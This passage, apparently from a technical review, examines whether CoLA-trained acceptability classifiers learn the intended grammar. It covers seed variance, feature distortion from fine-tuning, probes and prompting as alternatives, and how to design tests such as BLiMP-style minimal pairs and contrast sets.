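All the BERT experiments above start from one pretraining run per model size, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks, differing only in their seeds, on made-up statements about the locations of cities. They then fine-tuned each network on a new geometric task, using groups of cities that were all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, and tested it on groups that mixed the two.

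The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Networks that never generalised fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that did. When seven of the networks were fine-tuned 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for networks on the border between success and failure.

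Results from a city map may not apply to grammar, and some evidence suggests that grammatical preferences vary less between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models with three different seeds on minimal pairs, without fine-tuning, in 3,264 combinations of phenomenon and training set-up. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the best and worst seeds differed by a median of 0.02, though by at least 0.16 in a tenth of the cases. But models that consistently prefer the same sentence in each pair across seeds may still label sentences differently after fine-tuning.

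### How many runs a comparison needs

A single run's score on one unfamiliar construction says little about the method that produced it. Suppose a researcher trains n classifiers with each of two methods and compares the averages. If the standard deviation between runs is s for both, the difference should exceed roughly

2s√(2/n)

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table applies this to the spreads above.

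| Test | s | One run each | Five runs each | Twenty runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA's new publications (MCC) | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HANS, all overlap pairs (accuracy) | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| HANS, swapped subject and object (accuracy) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

One run is enough to detect a large difference on CoLA's mixed out-of-domain set, but not on a test of a single construction. The formula also assumes s is known, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends repeating an unchanged recipe with new seeds before comparing it with anything else. In that project, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test items, so the error bars papers usually print would have been too narrow.

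Averages are useful only if failed runs are counted separately. Preventing failures can raise the mean score on CoLA without changing what successful classifiers learn, as the longer training did for BERT, where the mean rose by 16 points. Averaging the successful runs can also hide differences between them, since a mean of 50% could come from runs that all mix two rules or from half the runs following one rule and half following the other. Researchers who want to know which rule classifiers learn with a given method should report the number of failed runs and the score of each remaining run.

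## What fine-tuning changes in the encoder, and whether other methods transfer better

A classifier can mislabel a new construction because its encoder lacks information about it, or because fine-tuning produced a classifier that does not use that information. The remedy is better pretraining in the first case, and in the second, a different way of training or a method that leaves the encoder unchanged.

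### Agreement in BERT before fine-tuning

BERT already encodes most of the information needed for subject-verb agreement before fine-tuning. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, tested pretrained BERT without fine-tuning by hiding one word in each sentence and comparing the scores BERT gave to the right and wrong forms. For "The game that the guard hates is bad", BERT received everything except "is" and had to score "is" above "are". The human figures come from an earlier study of nearly the same sentences.

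| Test | Items | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one noun between subject and verb | 24,031 | 97% | 97% | |
| Wikipedia, four nouns in between | 254 | 97% | 96% | |
| Real sentences with random content words | 383 | 83% | 80% | |
| Templates, prepositional phrase in between | 19,440 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Templates, relative clause such as "that the guard hates" in between | 19,680 | 89% | 85% | 85% |
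| Reflexives, relative clause in between | 22,400 | 80% | 76% | 87% |

In the Wikipedia sentences, every noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in number. The nearest-noun rule would get all of them wrong, while BERT gets 96% or 97% right. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, so memorization may have helped. Memorization cannot explain BERT's accuracy in the third row, where random words of the same type and form replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Accuracy is lower there, even though most of those sentences have no misleading noun, so BERT probably also relies on which words usually go together.

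Choosing between two forms of a hidden word is easier than labelling a whole sentence. It resembles gradient scoring, on which fine-tuned classifiers also do well. Goldberg left out sentences with words like "any" because the two sentences in each pair differed in two places. The results show that BERT has much of the information it needs for agreement, but they don't show that it has a usable cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

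### Probes before and after training on CoLA

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) tested whether fine-tuning on CoLA adds grammatical information to an encoder. They trained probes on every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer), before and after fine-tuning.

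One of their three probing tasks was to detect sentences in which two neighbouring words were swapped. They gave the probe either the vector of the start marker or the average of all the token vectors. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the upper six layers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the encoders to judge whether film reviews are positive.

| Fine-tuning task | Vector | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
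|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | start marker | +4.7 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| CoLA | average of tokens | +1.5 | +1.7 | +0.7 |
| Film reviews | start marker | −4.6 | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Film reviews | average of tokens | −3.2 | −4.9 | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA seems to have added little new information. Before fine-tuning, probes on the averaged vectors already did better than probes on the start marker. Fine-tuning improved the start-marker probes, but rarely beyond that earlier level. The information was already in the other tokens, and fine-tuning moved it into the vector that the output layer uses. In RoBERTa, the start marker also drew on more of the sentence's tokens in the last three layers after fine-tuning on CoLA.

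Fine-tuning on CoLA changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction on the other two tasks, which were spotting a replaced noun or verb and spotting two clauses in the wrong order. The lower layers of BERT and RoBERTa hardly changed on any of the tasks.

Fine-tuning also made BERT and RoBERTa worse at predicting hidden words, which Mosbach and colleagues tested by reattaching the word-prediction layer from pretraining. The decline was greater after fine-tuning on film reviews than on CoLA, and it came from the last layers. When a probe's accuracy falls, the information may be gone, or it may still be present in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

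These probes average over ordinary sentences, so they cannot show whether fine-tuning moved the vectors for constructions in CoLA's training set away from those for constructions missing from it.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that such a mismatch is a normal result of fine-tuning. They study a model simple enough to analyse exactly:

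f(x) = v · Bx

The input x is a list of d numbers. The table B, with k rows and d columns, stands for the encoder and turns x into k features. The k weights in v are the output layer. Training lowers the squared error on examples xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ:

L = Σᵢ (v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient for B is

∇L = 2 Σᵢ (v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

Each term contains v xᵢᵀ, a table in which every row is a multiple of the training input xᵢ. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then xᵢᵀu = 0 for every i, so no update changes Bu, the features that the encoder gives to u. The features of the training inputs do change, and v adapts to them, which leaves v with the wrong size or direction for the unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

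An example with two inputs shows the effect. Let x₁ be the severity of a sentence's agreement errors and x₂ the severity of its errors with "any", and suppose the right penalty is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained encoder has a single feature that responds equally to both kinds of error, so B = (1, 1), and an output weight of 2 would give the right penalty. All the training sentences contain only agreement errors, so x = (1, 0) and y = 2.

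If v starts at 0 and the encoder is frozen, v rises to 2 and the model is right about both kinds of error. Full fine-tuning also changes B. Each step changes B's first entry, b₁, in proportion to v, and changes v in proportion to b₁, so with very small steps v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, at which point b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The second entry of B is still 1, because no training sentence contained an error with "any".

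| Training | v | B | Penalty for an agreement error | Penalty for an error with "any" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Everything, from v = 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Fine-tuning fits the training sentences perfectly but gives the unseen error too small a penalty. Stopping early would not help, because that penalty equals v throughout training and never rises above 1.25. Training the output layer first does help, because it brings the loss on the training sentences to zero before the encoder can change. The gradient is then also zero, so the encoder stays as it was.

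The example assumes good pretrained features. If the right penalty for an error with "any" were 1, the fine-tuned model's 1.25 would be closer to it than the frozen model's 2.

### What the theorem assumes

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that:

- the encoder is linear, the loss is squared error and the training steps are vanishingly small;
- the training inputs span m directions, with m smaller than d − k, so many directions are missing from them;
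- the new inputs vary in every direction;
- the pretrained features are close to ideal ones that work for old and new inputs alike;
- the output layer starts from random weights or zero.

The error of full fine-tuning on new inputs then stays above a fixed bound throughout training, provided the pretrained features are good enough. As these features approach the ideal ones, the frozen encoder's error becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. The bound depends on how far the starting output weights v₀ are from the ideal weights v*, measured by

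φ² = |(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²|

This is zero if the output layer starts at the ideal weights, which is the argument for training that layer first. Kumar and colleagues prove that the two-step method avoids the error only for perfect features, and a frozen encoder would do just as well in that case.

CoLA fits some of these assumptions better than others. Kumar and colleagues note that in a common linear approximation of a neural network, d corresponds to the number of weights. For BERT, d is then about 110 million and k is 768, while CoLA's training sentences span at most 8,551 directions, so most directions are missing from the training data. Goldberg's results suggest that the pretrained features are good for agreement. The assumption about new inputs is more doubtful, since a sentence with an unfamiliar construction still shares most of its words and much of its structure with the training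 sentences. Its features will therefore also change during fine-tuning, though perhaps not in the right way.

### From images to text

Kumar and colleagues experimented only on images. Averaged over ten tests with new kinds of images, full fine-tuning was 59.3% accurate, a frozen encoder 66.2%, and the two-step method 68.9%. On familiar kinds of images, the figures were 85.1%, 82.9% and 85.7%. Fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder on new images in only two tests, both built to resemble the training images closely. It also did so when the researchers used an encoder with weaker pretraining.

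They also measured how far the features moved on one set of animal pictures. Fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on average for familiar kinds of animal and by 0.0167 for new kinds. The features of new kinds moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far. In a real network, then, fine-tuning also changes features outside the training data. The two-step method moved both by about 0.001.

Tomihari and Sato (2024) tested the two-step method on language in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*. They trained RoBERTa-base on tasks from 13 datasets, including CoLA, and report that the method beat ordinary fine-tuning on data from both familiar and new sources. Their evidence for new sources comes from sentiment analysis.

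Tomihari and Sato give a second reason why the encoder changes less. The output layer's weights grow while it trains alone, because larger weights make the probabilities more extreme, which lowers the loss on sentences it already labels correctly. On a small inference dataset, their overall size rose from 0.8 to 31, whereas ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.8. With large output weights, a small change in the features is enough to change the answer. When Tomihari and Sato scaled up these weights before fine-tuning, the features moved less.

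One disadvantage is overconfidence. In the worst-calibrated group of predictions on that dataset, the stated probability was off by 64 percentage points, compared with 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data reduced these errors to 14 and 26 points, respectively. This correction doesn't change any labels, so it matters only to people who use the probabilities.

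Neither study tests transfer to new grammatical constructions, and GLUE-X compared tuning methods only on inference tasks. Feature distortion is therefore a plausible explanation for the failures in acceptability classification, but it has not been tested directly. One could test it with little compute by fine-tuning the same encoder with and without the first step and scoring both versions on CoLA's two development files.

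### Retraining the output layer afterwards

A fine-tuned classifier that follows a shortcut may still encode the features it needs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned networks on data with known shortcuts, then froze all but the output layer. They replaced that layer with a new one, trained on a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

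In one of their tasks, a network has to tell land birds from water birds, and most of the training pictures show land birds on land and water birds over water. Ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the most errors. A method designed to protect such groups reached 90.6%. Retraining the output layer brought the ordinary network to 91.1% and the specially trained one to 90.0%.

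Izmailov and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on two text tasks. In one, negation words in the second sentence tend to signal a contradiction, and in the other, mentions of groups such as women or Muslims tend to signal a toxic comment. Across all their datasets, special training added at most one or two points after they retrained the output layer, so its usual advantage comes mainly from weighting the features better.

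This result is compatible with feature distortion because the two studies concern different failures. The bird pictures include some water birds on land, so training can form and keep features for them. Feature distortion affects inputs in directions that the training data never covers. Retraining a CoLA classifier's output layer might correct a bias against the word "any", which occurs in the training set, but it helps less with a construction that the training set lacks. Like inoculation, retraining the output layer also requires labelled counterexamples to a shortcut that someone has already identified.

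### Thresholds on sentence probability

The simplest method that doesn't fine-tune the encoder is to accept every sentence whose probability under a language model exceeds a threshold. It needs labels only to set the threshold, and it avoids specialising in one set of constructions. However, a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar, as the model by Hu and colleagues shows.

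Larger language models have not solved this problem. Wang and colleagues scored sentences by their average log-probability per token under six models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Their main measure, *AUC*, is the share of all possible pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence in which the acceptable one scores higher. On CoLA, the models reached an AUC between 0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

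If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.69 corresponds to an MCC of about 0.25 at the best threshold, about the same as the 2018 language model. Much better word prediction has therefore brought little or no improvement in judging acceptability from probability.

On the Russian corpus, the AUC was below 0.5 for all four models tested, so unacceptable sentences usually had a higher probability than acceptable ones. One likely reason is that many of the corpus's unacceptable sentences are machine-written, and text generators tend to produce probable words.

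A threshold chosen on one source can also fail on another. If the new sentences are longer or use rarer words, their average probability shifts, and the old threshold no longer separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences as well. AUC doesn't measure this failure because it is computed without a fixed threshold, but a classifier in use needs one.

### Probes trained on corrupted text

The same study, from May 2026, tests whether a model's vectors separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences better than its probabilities do. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and novels and corrupted a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. They then trained a probe to tell the originals from the corrupted copies using the frozen vector of the last token. They also chose the layer and the other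 settings using corrupted text, so the probe needed no human acceptability labels.

They tested the probes on CoLA, BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a set of 2,412 sentences from controlled grammatical tests. The ranges cover the six models.

| Test | Measure | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | AUC | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| BLiMP | AUC | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| SyntaxGym | AUC | 0.52 to 0.54 | 0.58 to 0.69 |

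This is a large distribution shift, since the probe was trained on random damage to sentences from newspapers and novels and tested on the precise violations that linguists construct. It still beat probability for every model on all three tests. It also transferred across languages. Trained on English with vectors from Gemma-2-9B, the probe reached 0.83 on Swedish (compared with 0.66 for probability), 0.70 on Italian (0.56), 0.70 on Japanese (0.59) and 0.65 on Russian (0.47). With the smallest model, the gain over probability was nearly as large in Russian (0.15), but it was much smaller in Swedish and Italian, and there was no gain in Japanese.

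The probe does more than recover probability from the vectors. Its scores had rank correlations of only 0.34 to 0.47 with probability on CoLA, and adding probability as an input did not consistently improve its performance. The probe was also worse than probability at distinguishing sentences that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", as we would expect from a measure of grammar.

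The probe's success varies by construction. These are the AUCs for Gemma-2-9B on BLiMP:

| Phenomenon | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a noun and a word like "these" | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| "Any" and similar words | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Question words and their gaps | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Questions out of phrases that block them | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Quantifiers | 0.56 | 0.68 |
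| Ellipsis | 0.59 | 0.67 |

Questions are difficult for fine-tuned classifiers too. The probe may do poorly on ellipsis because of how it was trained. An acceptable sentence with ellipsis has words missing, and the probe learned from a third of its training examples to treat missing words as a sign of corruption. When Wang and colleagues compared only the two sentences of a minimal pair, probability did better than the probe on ellipsis in all six models.

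The training data also limits what the probe can detect. A probe trained on BLiMP's violations detected the random corruptions almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but one trained on the random corruptions was much worse at detecting BLiMP's violations. Random corruption evidently covers only some of what makes sentences unacceptable. These results fit those of Li and Kim, who found that many kinds of violation share a direction, but that it was often too weak to label single sentences reliably.

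### Asking a large model

Another method is to ask a large language model directly whether a sentence is acceptable. The prompt can omit labelled sentences, so the answers are little influenced by any particular acceptability dataset, but they depend on the wording of the question. Wang and colleagues gave their six models a few labelled examples and asked for a yes or no, but the probes were more accurate on all three English tests. Those models were small and were not trained to follow instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

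Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, examined whether large models apply the grammatical rules that they can explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, had to choose the better of these two sentences:

- Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes.
- A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes.

The first sentence is the right choice because in the second, "only" applies to Danielle and "ever" is outside the scope of "only". Sonnet paraphrased both sentences in a way that removed this difference, noted that each contained "only" and "ever", and chose the second.

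Scheinberg and colleagues propose a remedy called *grammar prompting*. A large model writes an explanation of the relevant rule in about 250 words, and the prompt then includes this explanation along with the two sentences. They tested it on 20 types of BLiMP pairs that were difficult for GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy with explanations written by OpenAI's o1.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
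|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.0% | 79.8% |
| Request to reason step by step | 84.9% | 80.3% |
| Explanation of the rule | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Explanation and step-by-step reasoning | 92.7% | 95.2% |

Both models reached at least 97% on words like "any" and "ever" with the last kind of prompt, but only 82% and 75% on questions formed by moving a word or phrase out of a larger phrase that blocks such movement. Scheinberg and colleagues attribute such failures partly to errors in identifying which parts of the sentence the rule applies to.

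A more serious limit is that someone has to know which rule is relevant. When the prompt contained the explanations for all the constructions and GPT-4o had to pick the right one, its accuracy was 77.8%, hardly better than the 75.8% it reached with an explanation of an irrelevant rule. Three labelled pairs of the same type raised accuracy to 94.5%, but choosing them also requires knowing the construction, and a classifier for arbitrary sentences doesn't have that information.

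The models also chose between two sentences. Scheinberg and colleagues used pairs partly because, in early tests, the models tended to answer "yes" when shown one sentence at a time. High accuracy on pairs therefore doesn't show how well a prompted model would label single sentences, as CoLA requires.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Current models are much stronger, so these scores are not good estimates of what prompting can do now, although the items in M-GATE show that hard cases remain.

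The word "acceptable" can also mislead a model. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate general statements such as "Lions have manes", and the ratings depended most on whether the model treated the statement as true. People also judge such statements by their content, so this was not a test of grammar. The result is still a reason to specify in a prompt that only the sentence's form counts.

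### The methods side by side on CoLA

The table roughly compares three of the methods on CoLA. The MCC scores in the first two rows are converted from AUC using the best possible threshold and the bell-curve assumption, which favours them. The BERT scores are averages over Beauchemin and Khoury's ten runs.

| Method | Model | Use of CoLA labels | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Llama-3.1-8B | threshold | about 0.25 |
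| Probe trained on corrupted text | Llama-3.1-8B | threshold | about 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning, new publications | BERT | 8,551 sentences | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning, familiar publications | BERT | 8,551 sentences | 0.64 |

Fine-tuned BERT scores higher than the probe even on sentences from new publications, although the probe's vectors come from a model about 70 times as large. A drop in score alone is a poor reason to give up fine-tuning, because a method that never specialises can score lower to begin with. The probe has the advantage when no labelled sentences exist, as in many languages, or when the labels cover only a few constructions.

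The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing the encoder, because the probe and BERT differ in their training labels as well as their models. Isolating that effect would require training a probe on CoLA's 8,551 sentences, fine-tuning the same encoder on them, and comparing the two on each construction.

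## How to test whether the learned criterion is the intended one

Higher scores on new sources do not prove that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work on those sources too. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Think Twice* for question answering, in which a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. They split the test questions into two groups by a suspected cue, such as how close the answer is to words from the question, and measured reliance on the cue as the difference in accuracy between the groups. One training method designed to reduce reliance on this cue raised BERT's F-score on three other datasets by an average of 2.8 points, but the measured reliance also rose by 1.1 points. Models trained on other datasets often relied on the same cues, which would explain how a model can do better on new data without learning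 the intended criterion.

Such a difference can also arise because one group of questions is easier. When Mikula and colleagues split the questions by answer length, people also did noticeably better on one group. The researchers therefore compare each model's difference with that of human annotators.

The same could be true of CoLA's held-out publications, so a researcher who wants to know which rule a classifier learned has to choose test sentences that the rules label differently.

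### The steps of a test

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple way to score such a disambiguating test. The score of a classifier f on a rule h is the share of test examples for which f(x) = h(x). The two rules being compared, h₁ and h₂, disagree on every test example, so the classifier's scores on them add up to 1.

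This design also works for models that are prompted instead of fine-tuned. In one test, GPT-3 was prompted with 16 labelled examples that fitted both rules. On pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface cues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the intended rule.

A test of a CoLA classifier is more complicated, because its training set already exists and more than one rival rule may fit it. The steps are:

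1. State the intended criterion and its plausible rivals precisely enough that each rule gives every test sentence a label. "It uses surface cues" is too vague to test. "It matches the reflexive with the nearest noun" is precise enough.
2. Check that the encoder can learn each rule on its own, with control tasks like those in MSGS. This applies to the rivals too, because ruling out a rule that the encoder cannot learn is no achievement.
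3. Write sentences on which the rules disagree, and similar sentences on which they agree. The second group shows whether the classifier can handle the words and structures at all.
4. Hold out constructions and vocabulary, so that the classifier cannot succeed by remembering its training sentences. For CoLA, this means searching the training file for close relatives of the test sentences.
5. Train several classifiers with different seeds, since runs with equal in-domain scores can follow different rules.
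6. Ask native speakers to judge the same sentences, one at a time and without seeing the labels.
7. Report a score for each condition (a *cell* of the design) and each run, and not just one average.

### A worked example with reflexives

In simple English sentences, a reflexive pronoun such as "herself" must match the subject of its own clause. An obvious rival rule is that it must match the nearest noun before it. Suppose a researcher writes two cells of 100 sentences, half of them acceptable:

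- **Matching cell:** the nearest noun matches the subject, as in "The aunt of the girl admires herself" (acceptable) and "The aunt of the girl admires themselves" (unacceptable).
- **Conflict cell:** the nearest noun differs from the subject, as in "The aunt of the boys admires herself" (acceptable) and "The aunt of the boys admires themselves" (unacceptable).

The table shows how a classifier would score if it followed one rule perfectly.

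| Rule | Matching cell | Conflict cell | Acceptable half of conflict cell | Unacceptable half of conflict cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the subject of the clause (intended) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Match the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Match any earlier noun | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Reject every reflexive | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The nearest-noun rule and the rule that rejects every reflexive both average 50% over the two cells, so telling them apart requires a separate score for each cell. The nearest-noun rule scores 100% in one cell and 0% in the other, while the rule that rejects every reflexive scores 50% in both. Scoring the acceptable and unacceptable sentences in the conflict cell separately also helps identify the rule. A classifier that accepts a reflexive if any earlier noun matches makes all its mistakes there on unacceptable sentences, while one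 that rejects every reflexive makes them all on acceptable ones.

Three other wrong rules would still score 100% in both cells:

- **Match the first noun.** A third cell with sentences like "The boys said that the aunt admires herself" and "The boys said that the aunt admires themselves" exposes this rule, which scores 0% there. The intended rule scores 100%, as does the nearest-noun rule, so the conflict cell is still necessary.
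- **Match the verb.** The ending of "admires" already shows that the subject is singular, so a classifier could compare the verb with the pronoun and ignore the nouns. Changing the verb to "admired" removes this cue.
- **Accept "herself" and reject "themselves".** This rule fails if half of the sentences have a plural subject, as in "The aunts of the boy admired themselves" (acceptable) and "The aunts of the boy admired himself" (unacceptable).

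Real classifiers rarely have such clear profiles. Suppose one scores 98% in the matching cell and 70% in the conflict cell. It evidently handles the words and simple reflexives, but the 70% could arise in several ways. If both halves of the conflict cell are near 70%, the classifier may follow the subject in some sentences and the nearest noun in others. The researcher can then check whether the errors involve particular nouns or verbs. If it gets 98% of the acceptable half right but only 42% of the unacceptable half, it may be accepting sentences in which any earlier noun matches the reflexive, or its cut-off may be too low. Gradient scoring can help distinguish these two explanations. If 70% is an average over ten runs, seven runs may follow the subject and three the nearest noun.

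Some of the variation is due to the choice of sentences. For a true accuracy of p and n independent sentences, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a score of 90% on 100 sentences, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 6 points either way. At 70% it is 9 points, so a score of 70% is clearly different from both 50% and 100%. Each half of a cell has only 50 sentences, which widens the margin at 90% to about 8 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many sentences. The true uncertainty is larger if many sentences come from one template.

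Human scores are the standard for each cell. In the earlier data on reflexives separated from their antecedents by a relative clause, people chose the right form only 87% of the time. A classifier that gets 90% on similar sentences may be doing as well as anyone could expect.

### BLiMP and the missing conflict cells

Researchers can take some test sentences from existing collections. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, generated from templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words. The sets cover 12 phenomena, including agreement, reflexives, ellipsis and questions. People judged five pairs from each set, with 20 judgments per pair. The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of pairs, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time.

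Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues designed BLiMP for language models not trained on acceptability labels, but it can also test a fine-tuned classifier, which labels the two sentences of each pair separately.

Many BLiMP sets are hard to use for this test because they contain no sentences on which the intended rule and a simpler rule give different answers. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, note that BLiMP's sentences on reflexive agreement, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", have only one noun before the pronoun. Matching the pronoun with the nearest noun therefore gives the right answer every time. In four of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject is directly next to the verb. The other two have a distracting noun, but the subject always comes first, so a classifier could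 match the verb with the first noun.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each BLiMP set that refers only to words and their positions. The rules averaged 84.35%, and 14 of them scored 100%. GPT-2, the best model in the original BLiMP study, averaged 81.5%. These results show that an average in the low eighties is possible without analyzing sentence structure, and that the score on each set should be compared with a simple baseline for that set. They do not suggest that GPT-2 used similar rules, and the comparison is unfair to GPT-2 because the researchers could look at each set before writing its rule.

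Templates also produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues reply that implausibility may interact with the grammatical contrast, and cite evidence that implausibility affects people's judgments even when they choose between two sentences. The objection is stronger for a classifier that labels single sentences. If it rejects implausible sentences, it will reject both members of the pair, and its error on the grammatical one will look like a failure of grammar.

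Another recommended collection is LI-Adger, which has 519 types of sentence from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight plausible, hand-written versions with different words, so testers can check whether a model responds to the structure or to the words. Native speakers rated the sentences on a graded scale. Their ratings varied within a type by an average of 0.288 standard deviations, while the scores of the neural language models varied by 0.451 to 0.554, so the choice of words affected the models more than it affected people. Anyone testing a CoLA classifier on LI-Adger has to remove overlapping sentences first, because Adger's textbook is also one of CoLA's sources.

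Collections in other languages avoid some of these problems with different methods. According to *BLiMP-RO*, the Japanese collection takes its pairs from the linguistics literature, the Russian one alters sentences from corpora, and the Romanian one has about ten hand-written pairs per construction. Ten pairs are too few to score one construction precisely, but linguists can check them all.

### Disputed labels

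A test with wrong labels can make a good classifier look bad. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined the 348 BLiMP pairs for which individual human judgments are available. In 19 of them (5.5%), at most half of the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable. For example, the judges were evenly divided between "James is pleasant to flee from", which is labeled acceptable, and "James is apt to flee from". A disputed label is not necessarily wrong, since judges may speak different dialects or understand the task differently, but a classifier's answer on a disputed pair is poor evidence of the grammar it has learned.

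Human judges are slow and expensive, so a large language model could be used to find these pairs instead. Tang and Qu tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna against panels of people, comparing each panel and each model with the judges who were not on the panel. In the table, the result for the panel of models is the majority vote on which sentence is better. Gemini's ratings come from scoring each sentence separately.

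| Checker | Disputed pairs found | Flagged pairs that were disputed | Agreement with other judges' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 47% | 16% | 86.9% |
| Three people | 46% | 26% | 91.9% |
| Five people | 44% | 32% | 93.4% |
| Panel of three models | 11% | 29% | 94.9% |
| Gemini's ratings | 39% | 19% | 90.1% |

The panel of models agrees with the majority more often than five people do, but it misses almost nine in ten disputed pairs. Both are possible because most BLiMP labels are sound, so a checker that almost always accepts the label is usually right. Adding more people reduces false alarms but does not uncover more disputed pairs.

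Using a language model to clean up a test set can also inflate other models' scores, because it can remove sentences that people judge correctly and models do not. Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings to flag pairs in BLiMP and in a Quebec French collection, then tested ten smaller language models on the pairs whose labels people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the average score by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged.

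On BLiMP alone, 19 disputed pairs are too few to establish that the best model is worse than a panel of three people. The bias towards easier items is better supported. It appeared with all ten language models and all seven ways of checking, and in a Dutch collection that the researchers tested with a method they had fixed in advance. The order of the ten models hardly changed, so the damage is mainly to absolute scores, which researchers need to tell one rule from another.

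### Contrast sets

A *contrast set* starts from an existing test example and adds close variants, most of which have a different label. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose that experts write the variants by hand. For CoLA, one could start from "What did Bill buy potatoes and?", which is unacceptable, and add:

- What did Bill buy potatoes with? (acceptable)
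- What did Bill buy? (acceptable)
- What did Bill buy potatoes and carrots? (unacceptable)

A classifier that rejects every sentence ending in "and" gets the original sentence right but wrongly accepts the last variant.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets on reading, reasoning and sentence structure, though not for CoLA. One person could produce about 1,000 examples in roughly a week. Leading models did up to 25% worse on these sets than on the original test examples.

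The researchers also report *consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. This is a strict measure. If a classifier labels 90% of sentences correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all four examples in a set right only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. A consistency of 66% would therefore not suggest a shortcut. The pattern of errors within the sets is more informative, such as whether the classifier gets the same kind of variant wrong in most of them.

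Contrast sets keep the topics and vocabulary of the original data. This makes them good at exposing rules that work only because certain sentences are missing from that data, but a poor test of transfer to new sources. They also cover only the changes that an expert thinks of. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues advise against choosing variants because a particular model fails on them, since the set would reflect that model's peculiarities. They recommend that dataset creators publish contrast sets along with the dataset. It is too late to do this for CoLA, and anyone who writes contrast sets for it now already knows how BERT and its successors behave.

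### Which words a classifier combines

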